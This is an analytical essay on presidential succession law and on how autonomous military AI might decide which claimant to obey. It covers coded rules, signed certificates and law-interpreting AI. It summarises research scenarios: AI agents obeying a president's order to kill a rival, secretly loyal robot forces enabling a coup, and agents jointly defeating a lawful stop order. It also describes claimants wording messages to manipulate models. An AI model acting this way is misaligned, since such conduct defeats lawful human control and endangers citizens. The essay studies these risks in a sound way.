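William Eaton, a former senator from Connecticut, held in the nineteenth century that a president was truly disabled only if he was unaware of it and everyone else could see it. If the Twenty-fifth Amendment had used Eaton's test, no president could have handed over power before an operation.

The lawmakers who debated the Twenty-Fifth Amendment did set some outer limits on "inability." Bayh and Senator Robert Kennedy agreed that it could be physical or mental, and could be brief. Feerick concludes from the debates that unpopularity, laziness, poor judgment and impeachable conduct do not count as inability. These exclusions help people more than they would help a program, because the hard part of applying them is telling poor judgment from mental decline.

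The framers of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment left presidential inability undefined and instead chose carefully who would judge it. The vice president and the department heads see the president often, and would presumably be loyal enough not to abuse the power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5* (2024) notes that the framers still expected the system to depend on the good faith of the officials running it. Brownell, who helped draft the amendment, similarly wrote of relying on the officials' "constitutional propriety" and the public's "constitutional morality". A program can check whether eight department heads signed, but not whether they signed in good faith.

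### Three readings of "unable"

Yale Law School's Peter Gruber Rule of Law Clinic published a reader's guide to the Twenty-Fifth Amendment in 2018 and has since updated it. *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (Just Security, 2026) summarizes the new edition and sorts recent arguments into three readings of when a president is unable to serve. The narrowest requires a diagnosed physical or mental condition. The second lets officials infer a medical problem from the president's conduct without a formal diagnosis. The broadest requires no medical problem, so a president is unable whenever the vice president and eight department heads say so.

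The guide prefers inference from conduct, but one bad episode probably isn't enough. Officials would need a documented pattern, such as repeated incoherence or highly erratic decisions, and should consult medical experts who know the president's condition. They couldn't use Section 4 over policy or legal disputes, or because a president is slowing down with age but can still perform the core duties. Yet the guide would also let "unable" cover kidnapping, severe alcohol abuse and a conflict of interest that stops a president from acting in the country's interest, so even its preferred reading is looser than the label suggests.

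One of the core duties listed in the paper is "issuing rational commands to the armed forces". This test is circular for a machine that receives those commands, because it would have to judge whether an order was rational to learn whether the sender still had the power to give it.

Members of Congress and others have called for invoking Section 4 under each of the last three administrations. The calls in January 2021 concerned Donald Trump, after a crowd of his supporters stormed the Capitol. In 2024 they concerned Joe Biden, first over his age and then over a poor performance in a televised debate. In 2026 they concerned Trump again, after he launched armed attacks and spoke about them erratically, sometimes suggesting that the war was won and sometimes that he would destroy the other country's civilization. The table applies each reading to the public evidence.

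| Call | Diagnosed illness | Illness inferred from conduct | No medical link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, Trump | Not unable, since nobody had announced a diagnosis | Arguable, if his denial of the election result and response to the attack formed a pattern that doctors found significant | Unable if the nine officials say so |
| 2024, Biden | Not unable, for the same reason | Not on age or one debate alone; arguable with repeated incoherence | Unable if the nine officials say so |
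| 2026, Trump | Not unable, for the same reason | Not for starting a war; arguable with a record of erratic decisions and medical advice | Unable if the nine officials say so |

The disagreement had practical effects on 12 January 2021, when the House passed a resolution asking Vice President Mike Pence to convene the Cabinet. The resolution cited, among other things, Trump's alleged failure to provide for a peaceful transfer of power, which is evidence of inability only on a fairly broad reading. Pence read the amendment narrowly and refused, writing that it was for "Presidential incapacity or disability" and was not "a means of punishment or usurpation". Education Secretary Betsy DeVos is the only department head reported to have supported using Section 4.

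No vice president signed a declaration in any of the three cases, so a program like holder(t) would have returned the elected president's name throughout. The three readings guide officials who are deciding whether to sign. Once they have signed, a machine that checks only signatures acts as if the broadest reading were correct, because it has no information about their reasons. The Yale authors reject that reading as an account of what the law permits, but they can only ask officials to respect the limit. Judges may not enforce it either, because the Supreme Court has been reluctant to decide questions that the Constitution assigns to other branches. The Congressional Research Service therefore thinks the officials named in the amendment might have the final say on inability.

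### A signed answer for the machine

In the engineering version of this position, people apply the law, several institutions sign a certified determination, and the machine checks only that a valid determination exists. The determination might read, "From 14:05 today the vice president holds the powers of the president, as acting president."

Relying on certificates differs from writing succession law as code, even though Section 4 also depends on signed documents. A program such as holder(t) works out the legal effect of the declarations, whereas a machine that relies on certificates gets that effect from the officials who sign them. In 1985, for example, officials could have certified that George H. W. Bush was acting president, and software would not have had to interpret Reagan's remark that the amendment wasn't meant for his situation. The signers would also fix the time of the transfer,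 which matters because lawyers disagree about it. The Yale authors say power passes when the vice president's side sends a Section 4 declaration, whereas Neale reads Section 3 as requiring receipt.

The machine would do four things:

1. Look up who may sign, on a register that it cannot edit.
2. Check that the signatures are genuine and that enough people signed the same statement.
3. Check that the certificate is still in force and that no later one replaces it.
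4. Record the named person as commander or, if any check fails, follow a fallback instruction that commanders chose beforehand.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) draw the same line in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, which is mostly about how AI agents with separately approved permissions could together defeat a lawful order to stop. They argue that software can verify a signature but can't declare a constitutional dispute over unless the law authorizes it to. They also recommend that no single model or service decide whether an official is genuine or an emergency exists. Instead, independent bodies unlikely to fail together would each sign a claim, under a policy that states beforehand what happens when they disagree.

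Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, apply a similar rule to orders themselves. They worry mainly that companies supplying AI models could end up shaping military decisions. In their design, a model's output can never directly trigger military action, and only designated people or institutions can turn a recommendation into a decision. Doubtful or high-stakes cases go automatically to a higher level of review. They argue that a human "in the loop" is not enough of a safeguard unless that person can see where an output came from and reject it without breaking the system. Neither design has been tested in practice.

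The machine's task is easy because the difficult questions are left to the signers, and choosing the signers is itself difficult. Most of the obvious candidates have a stake in whether the president is found unable to serve. The vice president would gain power, the Speaker is next in line, and department heads can lose their jobs. Woodrow Wilson fired his secretary of state after hearing that the secretary had been calling Cabinet meetings while Wilson was ill, and Robert Kennedy worried that a formal disability procedure could provoke worse conflicts. It is also uncertain whether an acting department head may sign a Section 4 declaration. Feerick thinks the debates show that acting heads can, but Kalt and Pozen say the amendment's supporters never agreed on this.

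Some signers may be dead, so the system must work without all their signatures. If any two of five officials can certify a commander, though, two pairs could certify different people, and the machine would have two valid certificates. Requiring three of the five prevents this, unless somebody signs both certificates, and the system still works after two deaths. In general, with *n* signers, the required number *k* must be more than *n*/2, and the system can lose *n* − *k* of them.

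An attack on Washington could leave too few signers alive to meet the requirement. The rule could instead accept a majority of the survivors, but then someone would have to establish who survived. If a communications failure splits five surviving signers into groups of three and two, and each group believes the other is dead, both can produce a certificate that looks complete.

Even when the officials who can declare a president unable to serve are alive, they can also split into rival groups. Kalt describes a president who insists, wrongly in Kalt's view, that denying an inability restores the president's powers at once. The president fires the Cabinet and names loyalists as acting heads, leaving two people who claim the presidency and two groups that claim to be the Cabinet. When two lawful authorities give conflicting orders that both look valid, Sahoo and Shenk want machines to do nothing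 irreversible and refer the conflict to a higher authority. That works when two generals disagree, but nobody ranks above the rival claimants to the presidency, so the machines would have to wait for Congress, or perhaps the courts, unless other officials settled the matter first by accepting one side.

### Too slow or too partisan

Bayh's missile example can also be used to argue against his own amendment. The word "inability" is flexible enough for the vice president and Cabinet to apply it to half an hour of unconsciousness, but they would have to find one another, agree and sign before the half hour was up, while a program could react to the president's heart monitor in seconds.

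The charge of partisanship is just as serious. Executive Functions' *The Problem with the 25th Amendment* calls the president's hand-picked vice president a bad choice for such a decisive role. A vice president can keep a president in power against a united Cabinet, or join the Cabinet for personal gain. The vice president might also trade loyalty to the president for support in a later campaign. The article adds that the president starts with an overwhelming advantage, because the amendment doesn't define "unable" and so leaves much room to argue that the president is still fit. Kalt and Pozen mention scholars who think timidity is the more realistic danger, and suggest that television dramas such as *24* and *House of Cards* make this worse by usually showing Section 4 as part of a plot to steal the presidency.

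Defenders can reply that the system is more likely to leave a disabled president in charge for too long than to remove a healthy elected one, and that the framers had reasons to prefer that risk. The first step needs nine people from the president's own administration, and a contested case then needs a larger majority in the House than impeachment does, so a partisan takeover would be very hard to carry out.

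Congress can also try to improve the group that decides whether a president is unable to serve. An article in Executive Functions proposes that Congress use its power to replace the Cabinet in this role with a standing body, which could include medical experts and members less tied to the president. Congress would have to create the body before a crisis, because the 21 days it has to settle a dispute are too short to design one. The article cites the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 as evidence that Congress can agree on rules for a sensitive transfer of power. In 2017 and 2020, Representative Jamie Raskin introduced bills to create such a body from physicians and former senior officials. Each bill attracted more than 60 co-sponsors, but the full House voted on neither. A president could veto a new bill, and some critics think a body outside the executive branch would violate the separation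 of powers. The vice president would also still have to agree to any declaration that the president is unable to serve.

Preparation can save time as well. Reagan's lawyers compiled a binder of guidance on the amendment, which later White Houses updated and passed on until at least Trump's first term. A president can also sign a Section 3 declaration in advance, to take effect at a stated hour or under stated conditions, as Feerick explains in the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment—Section 3*. A stated hour needs no interpretation, but if the condition is medical, somebody has to judge whether it has occurred, and Feerick asks what would happen if the president said it hadn't.

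How much this delay matters depends on the machine. Very little is lost if a surveillance drone circles for six hours while officials argue. Using code wouldn't remove the partisanship either, since people would still decide what goes into its log, and they would also have to supply evidence to an AI that interprets the law. The reply is weakest for decisions that have to be made in minutes, the most important of which concern nuclear weapons.

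### Official promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have promised to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement is not binding, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), a review by a retired Air Force general. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the United Nations that they would maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but that text doesn't mention AI. An early draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI had similar wording, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

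In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to "the authority and accountability vested in humans" and would help speed up decisions.

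The latest exchange between Washington and Beijing is broader and vaguer. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China said in its own account only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

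Shanahan worries more about AI shaping what leaders believe than about a machine launching missiles by itself. An error in an intelligence system could reach a president's briefing without anyone realizing AI was involved, and an enemy could fake video of a senior official speaking during a crisis. Similar fakes could mislead officials who had to judge a president's condition over a video link.

These commitments to keep a human in control don't settle which human has the authority to decide. American doctrine defines nuclear command as authority exercised by the president. If a president and a vice president each claimed that authority, an order from either would satisfy the commitments.

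## The case for an AI that interprets the law itself

Coded rules and signed certificates can both fail when they are most needed. A program returns "undetermined" wherever the law has a gap, and a certificate may never arrive if the officials who should sign it are dead or divided. A human officer would read the law and make a judgment. Supporters of law-following AI think a capable machine could do the same. It would read the Constitution, the 1947 act and reports of the day's events as a trained lawyer would, and refuse orders from anyone without the authority to give them.

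### Reading the law instead of coding it

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, make the fullest argument for AI that interprets the law itself. They define AI agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and they want these agents to be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal instruction from its own boss, unlike "AI henchmen", which break the law for their boss whenever they expect to get away with it.

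Earlier legal scholars mostly assumed that engineers would have to translate each legal duty into code, because computers couldn't handle open-textured language. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models already read statutes and court decisions with some reliability, and that an agent could look up changes in the law and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. They therefore propose a general disposition to obey the law instead of a list of coded commands. They give priority to constitutional and criminal law and don't ask for perfect obedience to every law. They think the case is strongest where an AI exercises government power.

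One of their examples is set in 2032. A president who is losing a reelection race secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The order goes through an AI adviser that can pass presidential orders straight down the chain of command, a feature meant for crises in which the president can't reach the defense secretary. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have had two reasons to refuse, the duty to disobey such an order and the fear of prison, but neither applies to an agent built only for loyalty.

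That president really is the president, and the order is unlawful because of what it commands. In a succession crisis, the order may be routine, such as moving a squadron to another base, but the sender's authority is in doubt. To resolve that doubt, the AI would have to apply the same skills to the sender's claim to office.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a similar proposal because they worry about coups. Their paper, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), was published by Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, and some of them will refuse. Robots that obey one person would remove that obstacle. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Their training doesn't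 settle which comes first, and in some circumstances they carry out illegal orders.

Forethought wants fully autonomous systems to judge for themselves whether an order is legal, and sometimes to refuse an order that a military leader insists is legal. It concedes that people may be reluctant to trust machines with such judgments. A leader planning a coup could also use AI to write legal justifications that persuade other AI systems to help.

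O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI should follow the law rather than a set of values its makers think wise, because laws in a republic have passed through elected legislatures, while staff at a few companies would choose the values. People also broadly agree on where to find the law, and the law, unlike ethics, has procedures for settling arguments about its meaning.

The last advantage shrinks when the dispute is over who is president, because the president runs part of the procedure. Presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, though they usually delegate this power to the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether requiring an AI to follow the law would intrude on that power. In a disputed succession, each claimant could issue a binding interpretation that puts that claimant in charge.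 An AI could not decide which interpretation binds it without first deciding who holds the president's powers.

### A vice president and a Speaker both claim the powers

Suppose an attack leaves the president unconscious and the vice president in surgery. The Speaker of the House resigns from Congress, takes the oath and starts giving orders as acting president under the 1947 act. Six hours later the vice president wakes up, lucid but on strong painkillers, signs a Section 4 declaration with eight department heads, and claims to be acting president. The Speaker replies that the vice president is still too impaired to serve and that the declaration therefore has no effect.

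Under the 1947 act, a Speaker who becomes acting president because of an inability serves only until the president or vice president recovers. Neither the act nor the 25th Amendment specifies who decides whether a vice president has recovered. An automated squadron could therefore receive conflicting orders from the Speaker and a vice president who claims to have recovered.

Forethought considers three ways of training an AI to handle doubtful law, and finds a danger in each.

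Developers could train the system to infer what a rule's drafters intended. Applied to the 1947 act, this approach seems to favor the vice president, since Congress made the Speaker a temporary substitute. But if Congress wanted someone able to act at all times, it would hardly have wanted a heavily sedated vice president to displace a healthy Speaker, so its purpose doesn't fully settle the case.

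Forethought's objection concerns a different group, the people who write the AI's model specification, a document that describes how the system should act and that developers use in training it. These writers might have intentions that no other reader could detect. If an official drafting the specification privately wanted congressional leaders to win every doubtful case, a system good at inferring intent would obey the Speaker, to the surprise of everyone else who had read the document.

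An AI could instead predict how an appointed committee would rule. For questions of law, the obvious committee is a court. This ties the AI's decisions to an institution people already accept, and O'Keefe and colleagues find this approach more appealing than letting an AI act on its own legal theories. In the squadron's case, the AI would predict which claimant the Supreme Court would recognize.

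But an AI that predicts court rulings would have little to go on, because there are no Section 4 rulings to learn from, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. The AI would also need limits on what it may take into account. It shouldn't treat an act as lawful because it predicts that it can hide the evidence or bribe a judge. American federal courts face a mild version of this problem when they must guess how a state's highest court would read state law, and they plainly shouldn't base that guess on a judge's corruption.

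Forethought itself objects that complete deference would give the committee the power to stage a coup. If the justices announced tomorrow that they would run the government themselves, soldiers would ignore them, but machines that always deferred to the court would obey. In a less extreme case, five justices could favor the Speaker purely out of party loyalty, and the squadron, having accurately predicted their ruling, would obey the Speaker.

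The proposed remedy is for the AI to predict what the judges would decide if they were thinking clearly and acting in good faith. Davidson repeats the idea in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025. The host, Daniel Filan, objects that "good faith" is hard to define. Davidson replies that the law already relies on loose terms such as "reasonable" and that an AI can work with them much as people do. That is true of ordinary cases, but in a fight over the presidency each side would accuse the other of bad faith, and the system would have to assess those accusations too.

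The third possibility is to have the AI decide what a reasonable reading of the text alone would be. No hidden author or captured court could then redirect the AI. But someone may find a loophole nobody foresaw. For example, the Speaker's lawyers could argue that, since no one has the power to declare a vice president recovered, the Speaker remains in charge until the president recovers or the term ends. The words arguably allow this, though few people would call it reasonable. Forethought suggests training the AI to reject such loopholes, but expects the judgments to become difficult quickly.

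O'Keefe and colleagues add that an AI reasoning alone might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it, which could destabilize the legal system. Lawyers also disagree about how to interpret statutes. A textualist gives most weight to a statute's words and a purposivist to its aims, and the squadron's answer could depend on which one the AI resembled. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, treat this as a design decision that someone must make explicitly.

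Since none of the three methods is safe alone, Forethought falls back on testing. It says developers should put enormous effort and computing power into finding edge cases, including absurd and controversial ones. They should then test both the models and the specifications on these cases to find the principles that least often fail catastrophically.

In the squadron's case, testers might vary ten facts, such as whether the vice president can speak, whether an eighth department head has signed, or whether the Speaker resigned before taking the oath. If each fact has two possible values, that makes 1,024 versions. Testers could also swap the claimants' political parties, which should never change the answer. These tests would expose crude bias and inconsistency, but they wouldn't establish which answer is correct in the versions where good lawyers disagree. Someone would still have to decide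 what counts as a failure.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, suggests that military AI could stay out of truly ambiguous constitutional crises and leave them to human forces. Davidson's interview shows how staying out could favor one side. If a tenth of the automated forces were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other nine-tenths were designed to do nothing in a chaotic crisis, the tenth would be enough for the plotter to succeed. A coded rule that returns "undetermined" and tells every machine to hold its position has the same weakness.

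### How well language models read law

Some judges have already tried language models as interpreters. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". In an animal-cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm it. Supporters hope that models will reflect how most people read a phrase and give judges less room to pick the dictionary that suits them. Critics doubt that the models are reliable enough.

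*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tests a basic requirement, that a model give the same answer when it gets the same question twice. The test used 500 federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, with the names changed so that models would be less likely to recognize it. Three models then each answered every question 20 times, with identical wording and the setting that controls randomness at zero. A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers favored a different party from the rest.

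| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Agreement with the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

In a further test on 50 of the questions, o1 was unstable on 14. Its randomness setting could not be lowered, so that result isn't strictly comparable.

Agreement near 50 percent is less damning than it looks, because the judges had split over these cases too. It is more worrying that the same model gave opposite answers in different runs. A legal expert compared pairs of these answers and found no unsound analysis in either, only a difference in how much weight each argument received. In one free-speech case, all three models found in some runs that a restriction on business went further than necessary, and in other runs that it didn't.

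That variation could split a fleet of drones between two commanders. Suppose a model favors the vice president in 14 runs out of 20 and the Speaker in the other six. If 1,000 drones each ran their own copy, about 700 would obey the vice president and 300 the Speaker. Engineers could reduce the problem by running the model 21 times at headquarters and sending every drone the majority answer. If the runs were independent, the majority would favor the vice president about 97 percent of the time. The drones would then all obey the same person, even though the model's answers were divided.

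All four models are now well out of date. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5, according to the workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues. When GPT-3.5 took law school exams in 2022, its grades never rose above a B, while OpenAI's o3 got an A+ on several in spring 2025. GPT-4 recalled legal rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time on LegalBench but applied them correctly 82.2 percent of the time. Poor recall matters little here because succession law is short enough to give a model in full.

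Better exam results don't guarantee consistent answers when the wording changes. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested a range of newer models against the judgments of lay people and urges caution about using them to interpret law. It argues that training on huge amounts of text isn't enough to prepare a model to judge ordinary meaning. It also describes two earlier kinds of test. Choi had Claude 3.5 paraphrase a scenario, including the question and the disputed term, to measure how sensitive models were to phrasing. Another group made subtle changes to its questions to try to get the opposite answer.

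The deliberate version is closer to what a military system would face. Each claimant's staff would word its messages to the machines to get the answer it wanted, and could test them first on a copy of the model if it had one. An AI meant to judge between the vice president and the Speaker would have to give the same answer whichever side described the facts.

Models do closely resemble lay people on some questions. The workshop proceedings report a comparison of how models and human jurors decide whether someone was negligent. Jurors care more about whether a precaution is common than about its cost or effectiveness, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. The models' judgments also depended more on whether the precaution was common. Other comparisons found differences between models and people, which sometimes varied by model. These results are mildly encouraging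 for using a model to interpret a plain word such as "unable", but matching the public is a doubtful goal when the public is evenly split between two claimants.

There is less evidence about conflicts between rules. The appeals cases come closest, since each presents two competing legal arguments, but none required a model to choose which of two commanders to obey. A model could do well on all these tests and still fail when both orders are real and one claimant says that delay will kill people.

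Some researchers would let the AI interpret the law, but with constraints. Heydari and Leowald object that a language model alone can't reliably distinguish steps that follow from the law from likely guesses, even when it writes out its reasoning. They propose pairing a language model with a checking program to mark where judgment came in, so a reviewer could see, for example, that the squadron's case depended entirely on whether the vice president was fit. As evidence that laws can be translated into code, they cite a test on French tax law in which GPT-4.1 produced grammatically valid code 88.8 percent of the time, though that figure doesn't measure whether the code represented the law correctly.

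### What developers' rules say about legitimate power

Developers already write some law-following into their models' instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude, which instructed it to prefer responses less associated with "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". OpenAI's Model Spec required its models to "[c]omply with applicable laws". O'Keefe and colleagues were unsure how well the models obeyed these rules or whether they actively reasoned about their legal duties. Anthropic issued a new constitution in 2026, so the 2023 wording shows how the practice began rather than what Claude's instructions are now.

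A rule against illegal activity doesn't help the squadron much, because both claimants are telling it to comply with the law and each says that obeying the other would be illegal. To apply the rule, the system also needs a test for whether a person's power is legitimate.

Forethought proposes several rules that come closer to such a test. Government AI should follow only orders that fit the official purpose of the institution using it, and should not serve the private or party interests of the people in charge. Some acts that make a coup easier, such as secretly making an AI loyal to one person, may be legal, so specifications should ban them separately. Forethought also tentatively suggests an absolute ban on fully autonomous weapons firing at a country's own citizens.

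These rules would stop many abuses without requiring the AI to choose a president. The squadron could refuse to surround the Capitol no matter which claimant gave the order. But if the two claimants ordered it to defend different parts of the country, each order would serve an official purpose, and the rules would not determine which one to follow.

The public might never see the rules in a military system. Forethought recommends that developers share the full specification with several independent parties and publish a version with sensitive parts redacted. If the redactions covered the test for a legitimate commander, citizens would have to take a few insiders' word that the test was fair.

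### Would the machine choose the commander?

Critics can object that an AI with this job would do more than follow the law. If the text of the law doesn't settle who is in charge, and the machines that do much of the fighting all obey the vice president, they have in practice put the vice president in charge.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory of coups, which Davidson summarizes in the interview, strengthens the objection. Soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting each other, so a coup succeeds when its leaders convince the armed forces that everyone else already supports it, which is why plotters seize radio stations. Thousands of machines that publicly backed one claimant within seconds could create the same belief, whether or not they had read the law correctly. Human commanders might already be obeying that claimant by the time Congress assembled.

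Davidson accepts that automating the armed forces builds in an answer about whom they will support in a constitutional crisis, but thinks "there's kind of no way to not give an answer." A machine that obeys the last person recorded as president helps whoever controls the record, and one that stops operating helps whoever has other forces. Human armies don't avoid the problem either, because whom they support depends partly on a power struggle and partly on chance. An AI that applied reasonable principles might do better.

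This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a neutral machine is possible, but a weaker reason to leave the choice to an AI during the crisis. Coded rules and certificates also build in an answer, but people can read and debate a coded rule beforehand, and they can identify who signed a certificate. They can only estimate an interpreting AI's answer by testing it, and the real case may differ from every test.

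Filan raises a different worry, that machines could enforce the law too well. The United States began when colonies broke away illegally, and people living under a dictatorship might want its forces to be able to disobey. Davidson agrees that strict obedience could lock in too much. One suggestion in the interview is to tell the AI to be wise in a constitutional crisis and weigh what is best for the long-term future. Someone would then have to decide what counts as wise, which is the problem O'Keefe and colleagues wanted law to solve.

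More modest safeguards would limit how much depends on any one reading of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change the law for every AI at once, and suggest that three judges chosen at random from around the country hear such disputes first. Forethought would divide autonomous weapons among many human officers, or require several people to approve orders to large groups of them, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. It also wants more than one company to supply the AI, and a remote off switch that doesn't rely on the AI's judgment.

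Systems from different suppliers may still read the law the same way. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, the three models agreed with one another on 70 to 79 percent of answers, far more often than they agreed with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the cause might be similar training, or summaries that tilted the questions toward one side. If the cause is training, three companies' systems could make the same mistake about the Speaker.

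### Five questions that divide the three answers

Supporters of code, of human decision and of an interpreting AI could agree on most ordinary transfers of power. They part on five questions.

1. Does the text of the law name one commander at every moment? Code depends on this most, because each gap becomes an "undetermined" or a programmer's guess. Officials can fill a gap by agreeing on an answer, and an AI can fill it by deciding which reading is better.
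2. Can anyone establish the facts in time? A program needs somebody to enter them and a certificate needs officials who can reach one another. An AI could start from hospital bulletins and intercepted messages, but it might believe a fake.
3. What happens when some of the rules are secret? Programmers would need access to classified plans to code them, and the public couldn't check the result. Officials with the right clearance could apply the plans without showing them to a machine. An AI would have to read them and judge whether they were consistent with the public law.
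4. Should machines carry out orders that a leader wrote in advance? Code suits an order that takes effect at a stated hour. If it depends on the leader's death or on an attack, people may want to confirm that the condition has been met. An AI might go further and ask whether the order is still lawful in circumstances its author didn't foresee.
5. Who settles a dispute when two people have plausible claims? A cautious program stops, and a system that relies on certificates waits for Congress, the courts or enough officials to accept one side. An interpreting AI can act at once, but only by choosing between the claimants itself.

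## Does the written law name one commander at every moment?

On almost every day since 1789, the law has clearly named one commander in chief. But after an illness, an attack or a quarrel at the top of the executive branch, gaps in the 25th Amendment and the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 could give two people a claim to command, or leave command with someone who can't exercise it. A careful look at the record shows that a few of these gaps are only apparent. Others are real, and lawmakers knew about some of them when they wrote the rules.

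### The four days after a president claims to be well

After the vice president and Cabinet have transferred the president's powers to the vice president, the president can try to reclaim them by writing to Congress that no inability exists. Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment returns the powers "unless" the vice president and a Cabinet majority object within four days, but it does not specify who holds them until an objection is made or the four days pass.

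On one reading, the president regains the powers at once and loses them again if an objection arrives. Brian Kalt notes, in his essays with Pozen, that several commentators have casually assumed this. The same reading appears in official papers. According to the summary of Neale's report for Congress, the president resumes office on sending the letter, but according to the body of the report, the president must wait at least four days. White House lawyers under Reagan wrote contingency plans that the next two administrations kept. The plans lean towards the vice president keeping the powers during the wait but describe the point as "unclear", and their draft letter for a recovered president is written as if the powers return immediately.

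Kalt himself reads the text as keeping the vice president in charge until the four days are over, because the drafters wrote "unless" and not "until and unless". Goldstein (2020), in *Planning for Presidential Continuity*, a paper for incoming White House staff, adds that the drafters used "until" in Section 3, where a president's second letter is enough to end the vice president's service. They used "immediately" in Section 4 for the vice president's takeover, but neither word appears in the sentence about the president's return.

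The 1965 debates also suggest that the vice president remains in charge during the four days allowed for a challenge. Emanuel Celler, the amendment's principal author in the House, told members that the acting president would be "in the saddle" during that period. Representative Arch Moore proposed letting the president resume at once, a change he would have had no reason to offer if the draft already allowed it, and the House voted it down. Goldstein found many statements in the record supporting the vice president and none against. Goldstein traces the doubt in the White House plans, which was still there in 1993, to staff memos from the 1970s. The writer of one memo found the four days "less clear" than the later stages, but admitted that his search of the debates was not exhaustive.

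This evidence is strong enough that holder(t), the illustrative program that names whoever holds the president's powers, can return the vice president rather than "undetermined" during the four days. A programmer who relied on the White House's draft letter would have made it return the president.

A narrower disagreement is over when an unopposed president gets the powers back. According to Kalt and Lawfare's *What the 25th Amendment Is Really For*, this happens when the four days end. Goldstein argues that the framers meant four days as an outer limit. Representative Poff told the House that a president need not wait if the vice president agrees to an earlier return. Goldstein thinks the agreement of a Cabinet majority would probably be enough too, but concedes that the record doesn't settle it. If eight department heads accept the president's recovery on the first day and the vice president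 doesn't, there are again two possible commanders. The amendment also provides no document for recording such an agreement, so the program's log would need a new kind of entry.

The text leaves open whether Congress may vote again after falling short of two-thirds, but the same record contains an answer. Bayh, Poff and a 1965 House report all stated that once either house votes and falls short, the president resumes power immediately, even if some of the 21 days remain.

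The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, Goldstein and the Yale writers in Just Security all take the view that a Section 4 transfer begins when the declaration is sent, not when it is received. Goldstein points out that the drafters wrote "receipt" where receipt mattered, as in the rule that starts Congress's 21 days to decide. Neale leans towards receipt, as he does for Section 3.

### No vice president, or one who cannot act

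Amar and Amar warn in *Constitutional Vices* (2002) that the machinery of Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment "will seize up" without a working vice president, because it needs the vice president's signature. Before 1967, the vice presidency was vacant more than a fifth of the time. Presidents can now fill a vacancy, but confirmation takes time. The amendment's framers knowingly made no provision for a vice president who is alive but disabled, because the text was already long and a fuller version might not have passed.

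| Situation | What the law provides | What holder(t) returns |
|---|---|---|
| President disabled, vice presidency vacant | The Speaker should act, but no rule says who declares the president unable | The president |
| Both disabled | The same, and no rule says who declares the vice president unable | The president |
| President dead, vice president disabled | The vice president becomes president | The former vice president |
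| Vice president disabled while acting president | The Speaker should act, but no rule says who decides | The vice president |
| Vice president dead while acting president | The Speaker acts, and nobody can contest the president's claim to have recovered | The Speaker, until the president sends a letter |

In the first four rows, the program returns the name of someone who may be unconscious. It never returns "undetermined", because no document in its log casts doubt on that person. A staff officer would notice that the named commander wasn't answering the phone, but a machine would keep waiting for that person's orders and refusing everyone else's.

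Lawyers have proposed three ways of moving the president's powers to the Speaker. In one, Feerick suggests that the Speaker could decide alone, on the principle that a law giving someone a power in certain circumstances also lets that person judge whether those circumstances exist. The Justice Department applied this principle to the vice president before 1967. Letting the Speaker decide alone would give the Speaker more freedom than Section 4 gives a vice president, and the Speaker is often the president's political opponent. Goldstein finds that the two came from different parties in 36 of the 52 years from 1969.

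The Reagan-era plans would instead require the Speaker to act with a majority of the department heads, by analogy with Section 4. They don't cover how the president would return.

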